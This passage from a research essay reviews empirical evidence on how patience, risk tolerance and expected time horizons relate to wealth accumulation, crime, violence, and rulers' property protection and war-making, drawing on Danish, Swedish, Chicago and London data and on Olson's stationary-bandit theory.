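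The test can't distinguish a yearly γ of 0.75 from one of 0.99. Even the worst offer, 5 percent for eight weeks, amounts to about 32 percent a year, so someone who values these sums in proportion to their size should accept every offer if their yearly γ is above about 0.73. In the sample, 19 percent of people did move every block. Differences in γ between 0.75 and 0.99 can matter a great deal in theory, as in the case of the single temptation.

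Choices over small sums are also probably better at ranking people by patience than at measuring their discount factors. The average discount rate in the Danish sample was between 39 and 51 percent a year, depending on the estimation method. At such rates, a lifetime of future income is worth only about two years' pay, and hardly anyone would save for old age. By contrast, *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022) fitted a model of saving and schooling to data from many countries and estimated a yearly discount factor, γ, of 0.93 to 0.95.

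Sunde and colleagues used the Global Preferences Survey, which interviewed about 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012. Interviewers asked each person to choose between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months, then raised or lowered the later payment based on the answer. Five such questions placed each person in one of 32 ranges. People also rated, from 0 to 10, their willingness to give something up today to benefit more in the future. The survey's designers combined the two measures, weighting the payment questions at 71 percent, because this combination best predicted choices with real money in earlier experiments.

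All the survey payments were hypothetical, and a person may prefer money today because they doubt the later payment would arrive. A survey answer therefore reflects something like the effective discount factor, which depends on this doubt as well as on taste.

Measures of patience are also noisy. Sunde and colleagues cite a correlation of slightly below 0.6 between people's answers on two occasions. If the error is random, about 40 percent of the measured variation between people is noise, and comparing individuals will understate any effect of patience by about 40 percent.

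### Patience and wealth

Epper and colleagues linked their patience scores to Danish administrative records, which include bank deposits, shares, property and debts. They compared each person's wealth with that of people the same age. From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles above the least patient third on average. The gap was about as large between the most and least educated thirds, and about twice as large between people with the richest and poorest parents.

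People with the highest possible patience score ranked 11.4 percentiles higher in wealth than people with the lowest, a difference of about $33,000, or roughly half the median person's wealth. After the researchers controlled for 70 other variables, including education, income, school grades, parents' wealth and risk aversion, the difference was 8.5 percentiles. Risk aversion had no statistically significant link with wealth.

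The patient group also seems to have become richer mainly by saving. Among people with at least a month's income in liquid assets, patience was associated with a wealth rank 11.1 percentiles higher after the usual controls. The difference was still 7.7 percentiles with further controls for share ownership, investment returns and the interest rates people faced. This is consistent with Merton's model of investment, in which a more patient person saves more without taking greater risks. Among people with less than a month's income in liquid assets, patience had no clear link with wealth, perhaps because people who have run down their savings and can't borrow end up with about the same wealth, however impatient they are.

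Wealth might make people patient, rather than patience making them wealthy. To check this, Epper and colleagues used a cruder survey of 2,548 Danes born in the early 1950s, who had answered a question about patience when they were 18 to 21. Their answers still predicted their wealth about thirty years later. That later wealth probably didn't cause their answers, although a comfortable childhood could have affected both.

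Patience only weakly predicts how rich a particular person will be. In the Danish sample, it accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in wealth rank by itself, and for only 8 percent together with all the controls.

Sunde and colleagues found that patience also goes with higher income, but the size of the link depends heavily on what one compares. The table shows their estimates for a one-standard-deviation difference in individual patience, converted from logarithms.

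| Comparison | Difference in income per person |
|---|---|
| Between countries, with controls for geography, climate, disease and trust | 5.6 times as high |
| Between regions of the same country | 19% higher |
| Between individuals in the same country | 5% higher |

The first figure exaggerates the typical difference between countries, because national averages vary much less than individuals do. An increase in average patience of one standard deviation of the national averages goes with an income about 1.9 times as high. Even so, the contrast is too large for noisy measurement to explain. In the researchers' simulations, individual answers had to be almost random to produce it. The researchers suggest that people benefit from living among patient neighbours, whose savings and schooling make the whole economy more productive.

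The national comparison is also the one most open to other explanations. When the only control is world region, a one-standard-deviation increase in patience is associated with a 1.84 increase in log income. Adding measures of property rights and democracy reduces this to 0.77. Secure property rights may both raise incomes and give people good reason to wait for a later payment. However, higher national income alone does not seem to make people patient. If it did, countries that produce more oil should have more patient populations, but Sunde and colleagues found almost no correlation between oil production and patience.

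Comparing individuals is more useful for the question of power. Within the same country, a person one standard deviation more patient was about 4 percentage points more likely to have saved in the previous year and to have finished secondary school. These are modest but consistent signs that patience increases safe accumulation.

### Patience and crime

Theft brings an immediate gain and a risk of punishment later, so it resembles the single temptation, where patience should make an agent more careful. People who are more willing to take risks should also steal more, so a study needs to measure both patience and risk tolerance to separate their effects.

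The longest-running evidence comes from Stockholm, where researchers surveyed nearly all the county's 13-year-olds in 1966. Each child was asked whether they would prefer about $140 (in 2013 prices) now or ten times as much in five years. They could answer "certainly" or "probably" for either sum, or say they couldn't choose. *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior* (Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2014) traced the convictions of 6,749 of the boys from age 15 to age 31. The figures that follow are from this working paper, rather than the final version published in 2016.

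About 29 percent of the boys later had a conviction. Those who would certainly wait were 9.3 percentage points less likely to have one than those who would certainly take the money now, after controls for intelligence and for their parents' education and income. For property crime, which 14.5 percent of the boys were convicted of, the difference was 6.7 points. For violent crime it was 2.1 points and not statistically significant. The link between patience and crime was about a third as strong as the link between intelligence and crime.

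Impatient offenders might be easier to catch, so the researchers also looked at the records of child welfare committees, which received reports from schools, parents and shopkeepers as well as the police. These records showed a similar pattern for crime in general and for property crime. They do not rule out that explanation, because a patient boy might also be better at escaping a shopkeeper's notice.

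Almost all of the difference came from the roughly 6 percent of children who would certainly take the money now. Boys who would *probably* take it were no more likely to have a conviction than boys who would certainly wait, although both groups that preferred the money now were turning down a return of 58 percent a year. Åkerlund and colleagues suggest that only extreme impatience may matter for crime. Children who were certain about such a bad bargain may instead have been impulsive, or may not have trusted adults to pay in five years. Either way, the result gives little reason to expect that more patience would make an already patient person more law-abiding.

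The Stockholm survey measured patience but not willingness to take risks. In *Preferences predict who commits crime among young men*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2022) measured both with real money. They gave 18- and 19-year-old Danes choices between sooner and later payments, and between keeping a sum and investing it in a lottery. They then matched the answers of 2,254 young men to their criminal records.

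The table shows the estimated percentage-point difference in the chance of a conviction between men at the top and bottom of each scale. Each estimate holds the other trait constant. The full controls include self-control, school grades and family background.

| Offences | Men with a conviction | Most versus least risk-tolerant | Most versus least impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at age 15 to 20, without the full controls | 13.4% | 10.9 | 8.9 |
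| Any, at age 15 to 20 | 13.4% | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Any, at age 19 to 20 | 9.3% | 4.9 | 2.2 (not significant) |
| Property, at age 15 to 20 | 2.4% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Violent, drug or sexual, at age 15 to 20 | 4.2% | 2.3 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) |

Risk tolerance has the larger estimate in every row, and Epper and colleagues call it the stronger predictor. But the two estimates in the second row differ by 2.9 points and each has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

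The third row is the best test of whether impatience leads to crime, because it covers offences committed mostly after the young men made their choices in the experiment. With full controls, risk tolerance was a significant predictor of these offences, but impatience no longer was. The margin of error is wide enough, though, that impatience could still matter as much as risk tolerance does.

Both traits predicted property crime, but neither clearly predicted violent, drug or sexual offences, which poor self-control predicted better. This agrees with the Swedish results. People probably consider the consequences before a theft more often than before an assault.

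Other studies of offenders have found mixed results. The systematic review *Value preference in forensic population* (2025) found two that followed men over time. One followed 213 men on parole for about fourteen months, and how steeply they discounted the future did not predict whether they reoffended. These men all had a criminal record and a diagnosis of substance abuse, so they may have differed too little in patience for it to predict reoffending. The other followed 411 men in England to age 56 and found that those who discounted the future more had more convictions. *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use* (2019) lists several more studies that found a link, and two that found no difference in discounting between delinquents and others.

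### Whether patient people avoid risk

In the Danish crime data, impatience and risk tolerance were each about as strongly linked with crime when the researchers analyzed them together as when they analyzed them separately. This suggests that patience and risk aversion are separate traits, because both links should have weakened if the two measures had captured one underlying trait.

The Global Preferences Survey also measured willingness to take risks, by asking people to choose between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger one, and to rate their own willingness. Sunde and colleagues report a correlation of 0.23 between patience and willingness to take risks across countries, so more patient populations are slightly more willing to take risks on average. The link is weak and has many exceptions. Western Europeans, for example, are much more patient than the world average but a little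 less willing to take risks. People in the United States, Canada and Australia are above average in both.

Comparisons between countries can also be misleading about individuals. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the surveys that allow such comparisons. According to 190researchblog's summary of the review, in *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, richer people within a country are often more willing to take risks, while the populations of richer countries are often less willing. So in a country whose population is patient, rich and cautious overall, the more patient citizens might not tend to be more cautious than the others.

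These findings support treating patience and risk aversion as separate traits, as the formal models do. They give no reason to expect a patient agent to dislike risk itself.

### Wealth and power over other people

The wealth and crime studies support the claim that patient people gather more resources, but not that they want to rule. The studies did not record whether people sought office, tried to command others or tried to keep rivals from gaining influence. Money is power in the broad sense, but saving for a house or a pension gives a person little control over anybody else.

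A patient person could reasonably seek power or not. A political career may require years of poorly rewarded work before it brings any influence, which should put off the impatient. But a patient person could instead spend those years building a business or learning a profession, depending on what they want. Someone who values independence might save for decades so that nobody can give them orders, without wanting power over others.

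Violent crime is the only behaviour in these studies that involves controlling other people by force, and patience has little clear connection with it. But most assaults are not attempts to gain lasting power, so we would learn little about coups even from a strong connection.

According to 190researchblog's summary, more patient nations tend to have stronger democratic institutions, which limit how much power anyone can seize. This is compatible with the idea that people who value the future want protection from each other. But good institutions may instead make people more patient, and a nation's leaders may be more or less patient than its average citizen.

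Comparing leaders' patience with other people's would not settle the question either, because having power may make people more patient. In *Power and Reduced Temporal Discounting*, Joshi and Fast (2013) reported that people they assigned to a high-power role were more willing to wait for larger rewards than people in a low-power role. They argued that power makes people feel more closely connected to their future selves. If power does increase patience, managers could be more patient than their staff even if patience played no part in their promotion. A better test would measure people's patience long before they had any chance of power and then follow their careers, just as the Stockholm survey measured patience before tracking later crime.

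### Ability, upbringing and the law

Researchers can't randomly assign people a lifelong level of patience, so every comparison of patient and impatient people risks confusing patience with something else, such as ability. People with better grades or test scores tend to be more patient, and they also earn more and commit fewer crimes. Among the young Danes, after accounting for self-control, controlling for ability reduced the link between impatience and crime by roughly a fifth, from 7.6 percentage points to 5.9.

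Controlling for education can also hide part of the effect of patience, if patience leads a boy to stay in school and school keeps him out of trouble. In the Swedish data, controlling for the boys' later education reduced most of the estimates by about 40 percent. But education may also make people more patient. Åkerlund and colleagues cite a study in which randomly admitted applicants to a Mexican college later showed more patience than applicants who were not admitted.

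Law also affects how much patience matters. In Denmark and Sweden, a patient and ambitious person has lawful ways to get ahead, and anyone who tries to take power by force faces a much stronger state. The basic condition for a risky grab, pw > u, fails for almost everyone there because p is tiny and u is fairly high, so patience could hardly affect how many people attempt a coup. Its effect might be quite different in a country where soldiers regularly seize power and the winners keep it.

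The crimes in these studies also differ from a coup in the size and permanence of the prize and the possible loss. A burglar soon spends the proceeds, and one who goes to prison usually gets out. The evidence on crime is therefore closest to the case of a brief prize and a limited loss, where theory predicts that patience restrains people somewhat. It cannot show what patient people would do if both were permanent.

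The men in the crime studies were also young. The Danish records stop at age 20 and the Swedish ones at 31, before most people reach a position from which they could embezzle a large sum or take over an organisation. Such crimes may take years of preparation and so attract offenders who are more patient than thieves.

Even the most patient people in these samples have a limited future. A Dane in their late thirties can expect to live less than fifty more years, so even with no preference for earlier rewards, their future would be worth less than fifty years' income. For an agent with a yearly γ of 0.99 and no risk of dying, the future would be worth 99 years' income. Patient and impatient people of the same age also have roughly the same number of years ahead of them, so comparing them provides little evidence about how people would behave if they expected to live much longer.

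## Evidence from people and rulers who expect more or less time

Researchers can also compare people who may have similar tastes but expect to have different amounts of time left, because of an illness, a dangerous neighbourhood or an unstable regime. Those who face a higher background risk of dying or losing power have less future to lose, even if they care about later rewards as much as anyone else.

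For example, suppose two people each earn 1 a year and have a yearly γ of 0.97. Later income is worth about 24 to the one with a 1 percent chance of dying each year, and about 7 to the one with a 10 percent chance. The table shows how they would act.

| Choice | Hazard of 1 percent | Hazard of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Take 5 at once, with a 40 percent chance of ending | Refuses | Accepts |
| Pay 10 now to earn 1 more in every later year | Pays | Does not pay |
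| Attempt a grab that would remove the hazard but is fatal if it fails | Needs a 76 percent chance of success | Needs a 24 percent chance |

Danger makes people more willing to gamble for a quick gain if they have little future to lose, and to gamble for safety if success could still give them a long future. To tell these motives apart, we have to ask whether the act could have made the person safer. A threatened ruler may save himself by arresting the plotters, for example, but a sick person can't cure an illness by robbing a shop.

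Expected time rarely changes alone, however. Bad news about it can also affect a person's mood, health and income, and may change their tastes.

### Short lives and violence

In a 1997 study, Margo Wilson and Martin Daly compared Chicago's 77 neighbourhoods, where male life expectancy ranged from 54 to 77 years and homicide rates varied more than a hundredfold. They excluded homicides when calculating life expectancy, so that the killings themselves would not lower it, and still found a correlation of −0.88 between life expectancy and the homicide rate. Economic inequality also helped to predict homicide. Wilson and Daly argued that young men who see others die early discount the future more and take greater risks in competing for status.

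McLaughlin and Pound (2024), in *Economic Inequality, Life Expectancy, and Interpersonal Violence in London Neighborhoods*, found a similar pattern in 533 London wards. They used police records of about 250,000 violent crimes over two years, of which only about 250 were homicides, and separate ambulance records of assaults. Wards where men lived longer had less violence on both measures, with correlations of about −0.57. After controlling for income, inequality and female life expectancy, each additional year of male life expectancy was associated with about 10 percent less police-recorded violence. Neither average income nor female life expectancy predicted this violence once the other measures were included.

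McLaughlin and Pound consider the difference between the sexes consistent with Wilson and Daly's theory, because men commit most violence and may have more to gain from extreme risks. In a national survey from the same period, 84 percent of violent incidents involved only male offenders. But male life expectancy may also be more closely related than female life expectancy to other causes of violence, such as heavy drinking or unemployment.

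Neighbourhoods where people die younger also differ in many other ways. *Association of community-level inequities and premature mortality* (Lange-Maia and De Maio, 2018) reports that life expectancy in Chicago still ranged from about 69 to 85 years, and notes that earlier work in New York and Boston had strongly linked early death to racial and economic segregation. Segregation could increase violence without changing how far ahead anyone thinks. The London figures also record violence by where it happened, and some offenders may have lived elsewhere.

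A rough calculation suggests that expected time cannot explain the whole pattern. Suppose one twenty-year-old in Chicago can expect to live 35 more years and a second can expect 57, and that both have a yearly γ of 0.97 and a constant risk of death. A steady income of 1 a year is worth about 17 to the first and 21 to the second. The second has about a quarter more to lose, which is unlikely by itself to produce a hundredfold difference in homicide. The effect might be larger if violence spreads, because a man surrounded by armed rivals has more reason to arm himself.

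The neighbourhood studies therefore give some support to the view that people with more to lose are more careful, but they don't separate this effect from a possible security motive. In a dangerous neighbourhood, a reputation for violence might protect a man from attack, so some of his violence could be an attempt to live longer.

### Learning that life will be short

Huntington's disease allows a cleaner comparison. The disease gradually destroys a person's control of movement and thought, usually from middle age, and leads to an early death. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation. Some find out from a genetic test, and others when symptoms appear.

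Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who had started with the same risk of carrying the Huntington's disease mutation. Those who had the mutation completed less education and job training. The researchers estimated that a 10 percent reduction in life expectancy lowers college attendance by about 10 percent. An earlier version of the paper estimated a smaller effect on college completion, about 4 percent.

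Because children inherit the mutation by chance, family background is much less of a problem here than in the neighbourhood studies. The disease could still interfere with schooling before diagnosis, and news of the mutation might cause depression that makes college harder. People who choose to take the test may also differ from those who prefer not to know.

The result fits the accumulation argument well. Education takes time and money now, and its benefits are spread over a working life, so a person who expects a shorter one has less reason to invest in it. At the time of the study, carriers could do nothing to remove the danger, which rules out a security motive. But giving up a degree doesn't put a carrier's life at risk, so the finding is little evidence about whether carriers become more reckless.

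### Why older people take fewer risks

In surveys, old people take the fewest risks, even though they have the least time left. This suggests that having less to lose is not enough to make people bold.

*Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) used repeated surveys of Dutch and German adults under 80. The German survey asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, while the Dutch one asked whether they agreed with six statements about financial risk. In both countries, willingness fell by about 0.023 standard deviations a year until around age 65, then more slowly. Over ten years, the drop equals about half the difference between men and women. Germans who chose between real lotteries showed a similar pattern.

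In surveys of different age groups, a difference between generations can look like an effect of ageing, because today's seventy-year-olds grew up in a different world from today's twenty-year-olds. Researchers can't control separately for age, year of birth and year of survey, since any two of these determine the third. Dohmen and colleagues replaced the year of survey with economic growth in that year, assuming that attitudes change from year to year mainly because of the economy. They also followed the same people over time. Willingness to take risks still fell with age, although more slowly in the Dutch data.

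*Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (2023) later confirmed the decline using repeated surveys of 187,733 people in 26 samples from 19 countries. Older people were less willing to take risks with money, driving, recreation, work and health, though the size of the difference varied widely.

A shorter planning horizon doesn't seem to explain why people become less willing to take risks as they age. In one German survey, people reported how often they thought about the future one, five and ten years ahead. Controlling for their answers left the age pattern virtually unchanged. Dohmen and colleagues found that people began to give less weight to the future only after about age 60, decades after their willingness to take risks had started to fall. They suggest that biological ageing may be a cause, and cite evidence linking the decline in willingness to take risks to weaker cognitive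 abilities.

These findings count against a simple rule that people with little to lose become reckless, but they don't refute the argument from continuation value. An old person has less to lose and also less time to enjoy a lasting gain, so the two effects may cancel. Most of the risks in the surveys also wouldn't kill the person, who could then try again. A 30-year-old who loses money on shares has decades of work left to earn it back, which a 75-year-old may not have.

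Researchers since the nineteenth century have found that crime declines with age. This is harder to reconcile with the rule, because crime often brings a quick gain, which should appeal more to someone with little time left. But strength, opportunity and the need for status also change over a lifetime, and these changes seem to outweigh the effect of having less to lose.

Willingness to take risks tends to decline less with age in countries where living conditions are harder. Mata, Josef and Hertwig (2016), in *Propensity for Risk Taking*, analysed answers from 147,118 people in 77 countries, who rated how much they resembled a person for whom adventure, risk and an exciting life are important. Older people scored lower in the vast majority of countries, but greater hardship was associated with a flatter decline (a correlation of 0.56) and somewhat higher scores among young adults. In Nigeria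 and Mali, age made little difference.

The researchers explain this with life-history theory, which concerns how organisms divide time and energy between survival and reproduction. Where many people die young, an organism may leave more offspring by competing hard and breeding early than by protecting a life that will probably be short. That would fit the argument that agents with more to lose take fewer risks. However, the hardship index combines life expectancy with infant mortality, homicide, income, inequality and girls' access to schooling, so we can't tell whether how long people expect to live matters most. Old people in poor countries may also have to keep taking risks because they have no pension.

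Colin Clark proposed a similar principle for other animals in 1994. Under his "asset-protection principle", an animal with more future reproduction to lose should take fewer risks with predators. Nicholas Moran and colleagues tested this in 2021 by combining 126 experiments in which researchers had changed animals' diets and then measured their behaviour. Poorly fed animals took about 26 percent more risk than well-fed ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 39 percent. This agrees with Clark's principle, since an animal in good condition can usually expect more offspring, but a hungry animal also leaves shelter because it needs food now. As with people in poor neighbourhoods, it is hard to separate the effect of having little to lose from the effect of being in need.

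### Secure and insecure rulers

Rulers are a better test of whether patience makes an agent seek more power, because they already have some and can use it to get more. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) argues that how long rulers expect to stay in power affects how they treat their subjects. Under anarchy, "roving bandits" steal whatever they can, and people have little reason to produce anything. If one bandit defeats the rest and stays, he can replace theft with regular taxes. This "stationary bandit" gains when his subjects prosper, so he keeps order and pays for public goods that make them more productive.

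The argument depends on the ruler expecting to stay. Olson pointed out that a ruler who expects a short reign gains by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield while he holds power. Suppose an estate is worth 100 and pays 8 a year in tax. Those taxes are worth about 202 to a ruler with a yearly γ of 0.97 and a 1 percent chance of losing power each year, so he leaves the estate alone. If his chance of losing power is 10 percent a year, they are worth only 63, and he seizes it. Security restrains a ruler only if he is also fairly patient. A ruler with a 1 percent chance of losing power but a γ of 0.9 would seize the estate too, because he values the taxes at only 73.

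Dourado draws out two predictions in *An Olsonian puzzle*. Other things being equal, rulers who feel secure should set lower tax rates than those who fear being deposed, and they should be more likely to invest in public goods. A ruler who feels secure may still collect more revenue, because he takes a smaller share of a larger economy.

Olson and three colleagues tested part of this theory in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996). They found a strong relationship between an autocrat's time in power and property and contract rights, which were better protected in countries whose autocrats had ruled for longer.

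Olson's theory predicts this, but a ruler's years in power so far are an imperfect measure of the years he expects to have left. A dictator who has ruled for forty years may be eighty and ill. Respecting property could also help a ruler stay in power longer, by making his country richer and his enemies fewer. And if rulers who plunder soon fall, long-serving rulers will be more restrained on average even if no ruler ever changes his behaviour.

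A later study, *Property rights in dictatorships*, compares monarchies with military, one-party and multiparty autocracies, and argues that each type of regime gives its rulers a different time horizon. A king who expects his family to succeed him has reason to care about what happens after his death, and his allies can be fairly sure who will belong to the future elite. Monarchies protected property well compared with other dictatorships, and even with democracies. This comparison is useful because it doesn't rely on how long a particular ruler has survived. But monarchies differ from other regimes in more than the line of succession, and some have enough oil revenue that they have little need to seize other property.

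There are also well-known exceptions. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats a lasting ruler like a profit-maximising business, which Stalin and Mao were not. After defeating his main rivals, Stalin forced peasants off their own land and into collective farms, and millions died in the famine that followed. He was apparently willing to give up a great deal of output to gain control over the countryside.

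Rulers' goals may therefore matter as much as how long they expect to rule. Economic growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, with both very good and very bad results. Millemaci and colleagues (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, call this one of the best-established findings in research comparing the two. They suggest that the most natural explanation may be that autocrats differ in how much they care about their people's welfare. A ruler who expects a longer reign has more reason to plan ahead, whatever his goals. He could hold back development if he expects a richer middle class to demand a share of power.

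### How lasting rulers gain power

None of these studies measured whether secure rulers became more powerful. Olson's argument implies that they would, mainly by accumulating resources safely. A ruler who protects farms and builds roads will later have more to tax, and he can spend the money on soldiers as well as schools.

Many rulers also gain power by removing people who could depose them. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that about two thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally after the Second World War fell to insiders, such as ministers or army officers. In his account, a new dictator depends on these insiders, who can threaten to replace him. If he survives, he may take power from them in steps that are each too small to justify a risky coup, until they can no longer remove him.

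This complicates the link between time and restraint, because a long reign can result from gathering power rather than cause it. It also makes gathering power hard to separate from seeking security. For example, a dictator who puts a loyal relative in charge of the army becomes both more powerful and safer.

Stalin's purges are an extreme example. According to Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 speech to the party, 98 of the 139 members and candidates elected to the Central Committee in 1934 were later arrested and shot. The security motive would explain this if Stalin feared that they might one day depose him, but if he already felt safe, he may have wanted complete control for its own sake. Either way, he could kill them with little immediate risk to himself, so the purges were not a risky grab for power as a coup would be.

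Overall, the evidence on long-serving rulers fits safe accumulation and self-protection better than risky grabs for power. It doesn't show that expecting a long reign made them want more power than other rulers did.

### Leaders who gamble on war

A leader who expects to lose office soon has less to lose from a dangerous policy. George Downs and David Rocke modelled this in 1994 as "gambling for resurrection". If a war is going badly and the public will remove the leader for losing it, fighting on gives the leader some chance of winning and staying in office, while most of the harm falls on soldiers and taxpayers. A bank whose licence has lost its value has a similar reason to gamble with its depositors' money.

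How much risk a leader will take depends on what would happen to him if he lost office. Suppose he values staying in power at 100 and being killed after a defeat at 0. If a settlement would also lead to his death, any chance of victory is worth taking. If a settlement would let him retire safely, which he values at 40, he needs at least a 40 percent chance of victory. As in the basic gamble, greater patience may not change his choice.

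Hein Goemans developed this point in *War and Punishment* (2000). Democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose office but keep their freedom, and highly repressive dictators can often survive a modest defeat. Rulers of regimes in between may face exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat. A disastrous defeat would be little worse for them, so they have reason to fight on for a victory large enough to satisfy their opponents at home. Goemans used this to explain why Germany's leaders raised their war aims during the First World War as their chances of winning fell.

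In a later study, published in 2003, Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans reported that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose. One possible reason is that a crisis might bring down a leader with a weak hold on power. It may also be easier to keep fighting a war than to persuade a country to begin one.

*Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) separates leaders by how they were likely to lose office. Leaders at high risk of violent removal were more likely to start conflicts, but those who could expect to leave by regular means were not. This supports the security motive more than an explanation based only on having little time left. Both kinds of leader may expect a short future in office, but only the first has to fear for his life or freedom, and a successful war might weaken the people who threaten him. A government that wants such a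 leader to make peace might therefore do better to offer him safe exile than to increase the threat against him.

### Older leaders and conflict

Age seems to affect leaders differently from other people. Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam reported in 2005 that older leaders were generally more likely to start military disputes and to escalate them. But in personalist dictatorships, where power depends more on one person than on a party or the army, younger leaders were more prone to conflict.

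The general result could mean that older leaders take more risks because they have fewer years to lose, or that they hurry to secure a legacy. However, national leaders are unusual people, and those who reach office late may differ from those who reach it young. A country that already expects a conflict might also prefer an older, more experienced leader.

Time alone doesn't easily explain why personalist dictators are an exception, since they grow old too. A young dictator may need to intimidate rivals before his position is safe, while an old one may already have removed them. That would again suggest that security matters, although a young dictator also has more years to enjoy whatever he wins.

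Military disputes are a weak test of leaders' willingness to risk everything, because they include threats and shows of force as well as wars. A president who sends warships near a rival's coast usually doesn't put his life or office in serious danger.
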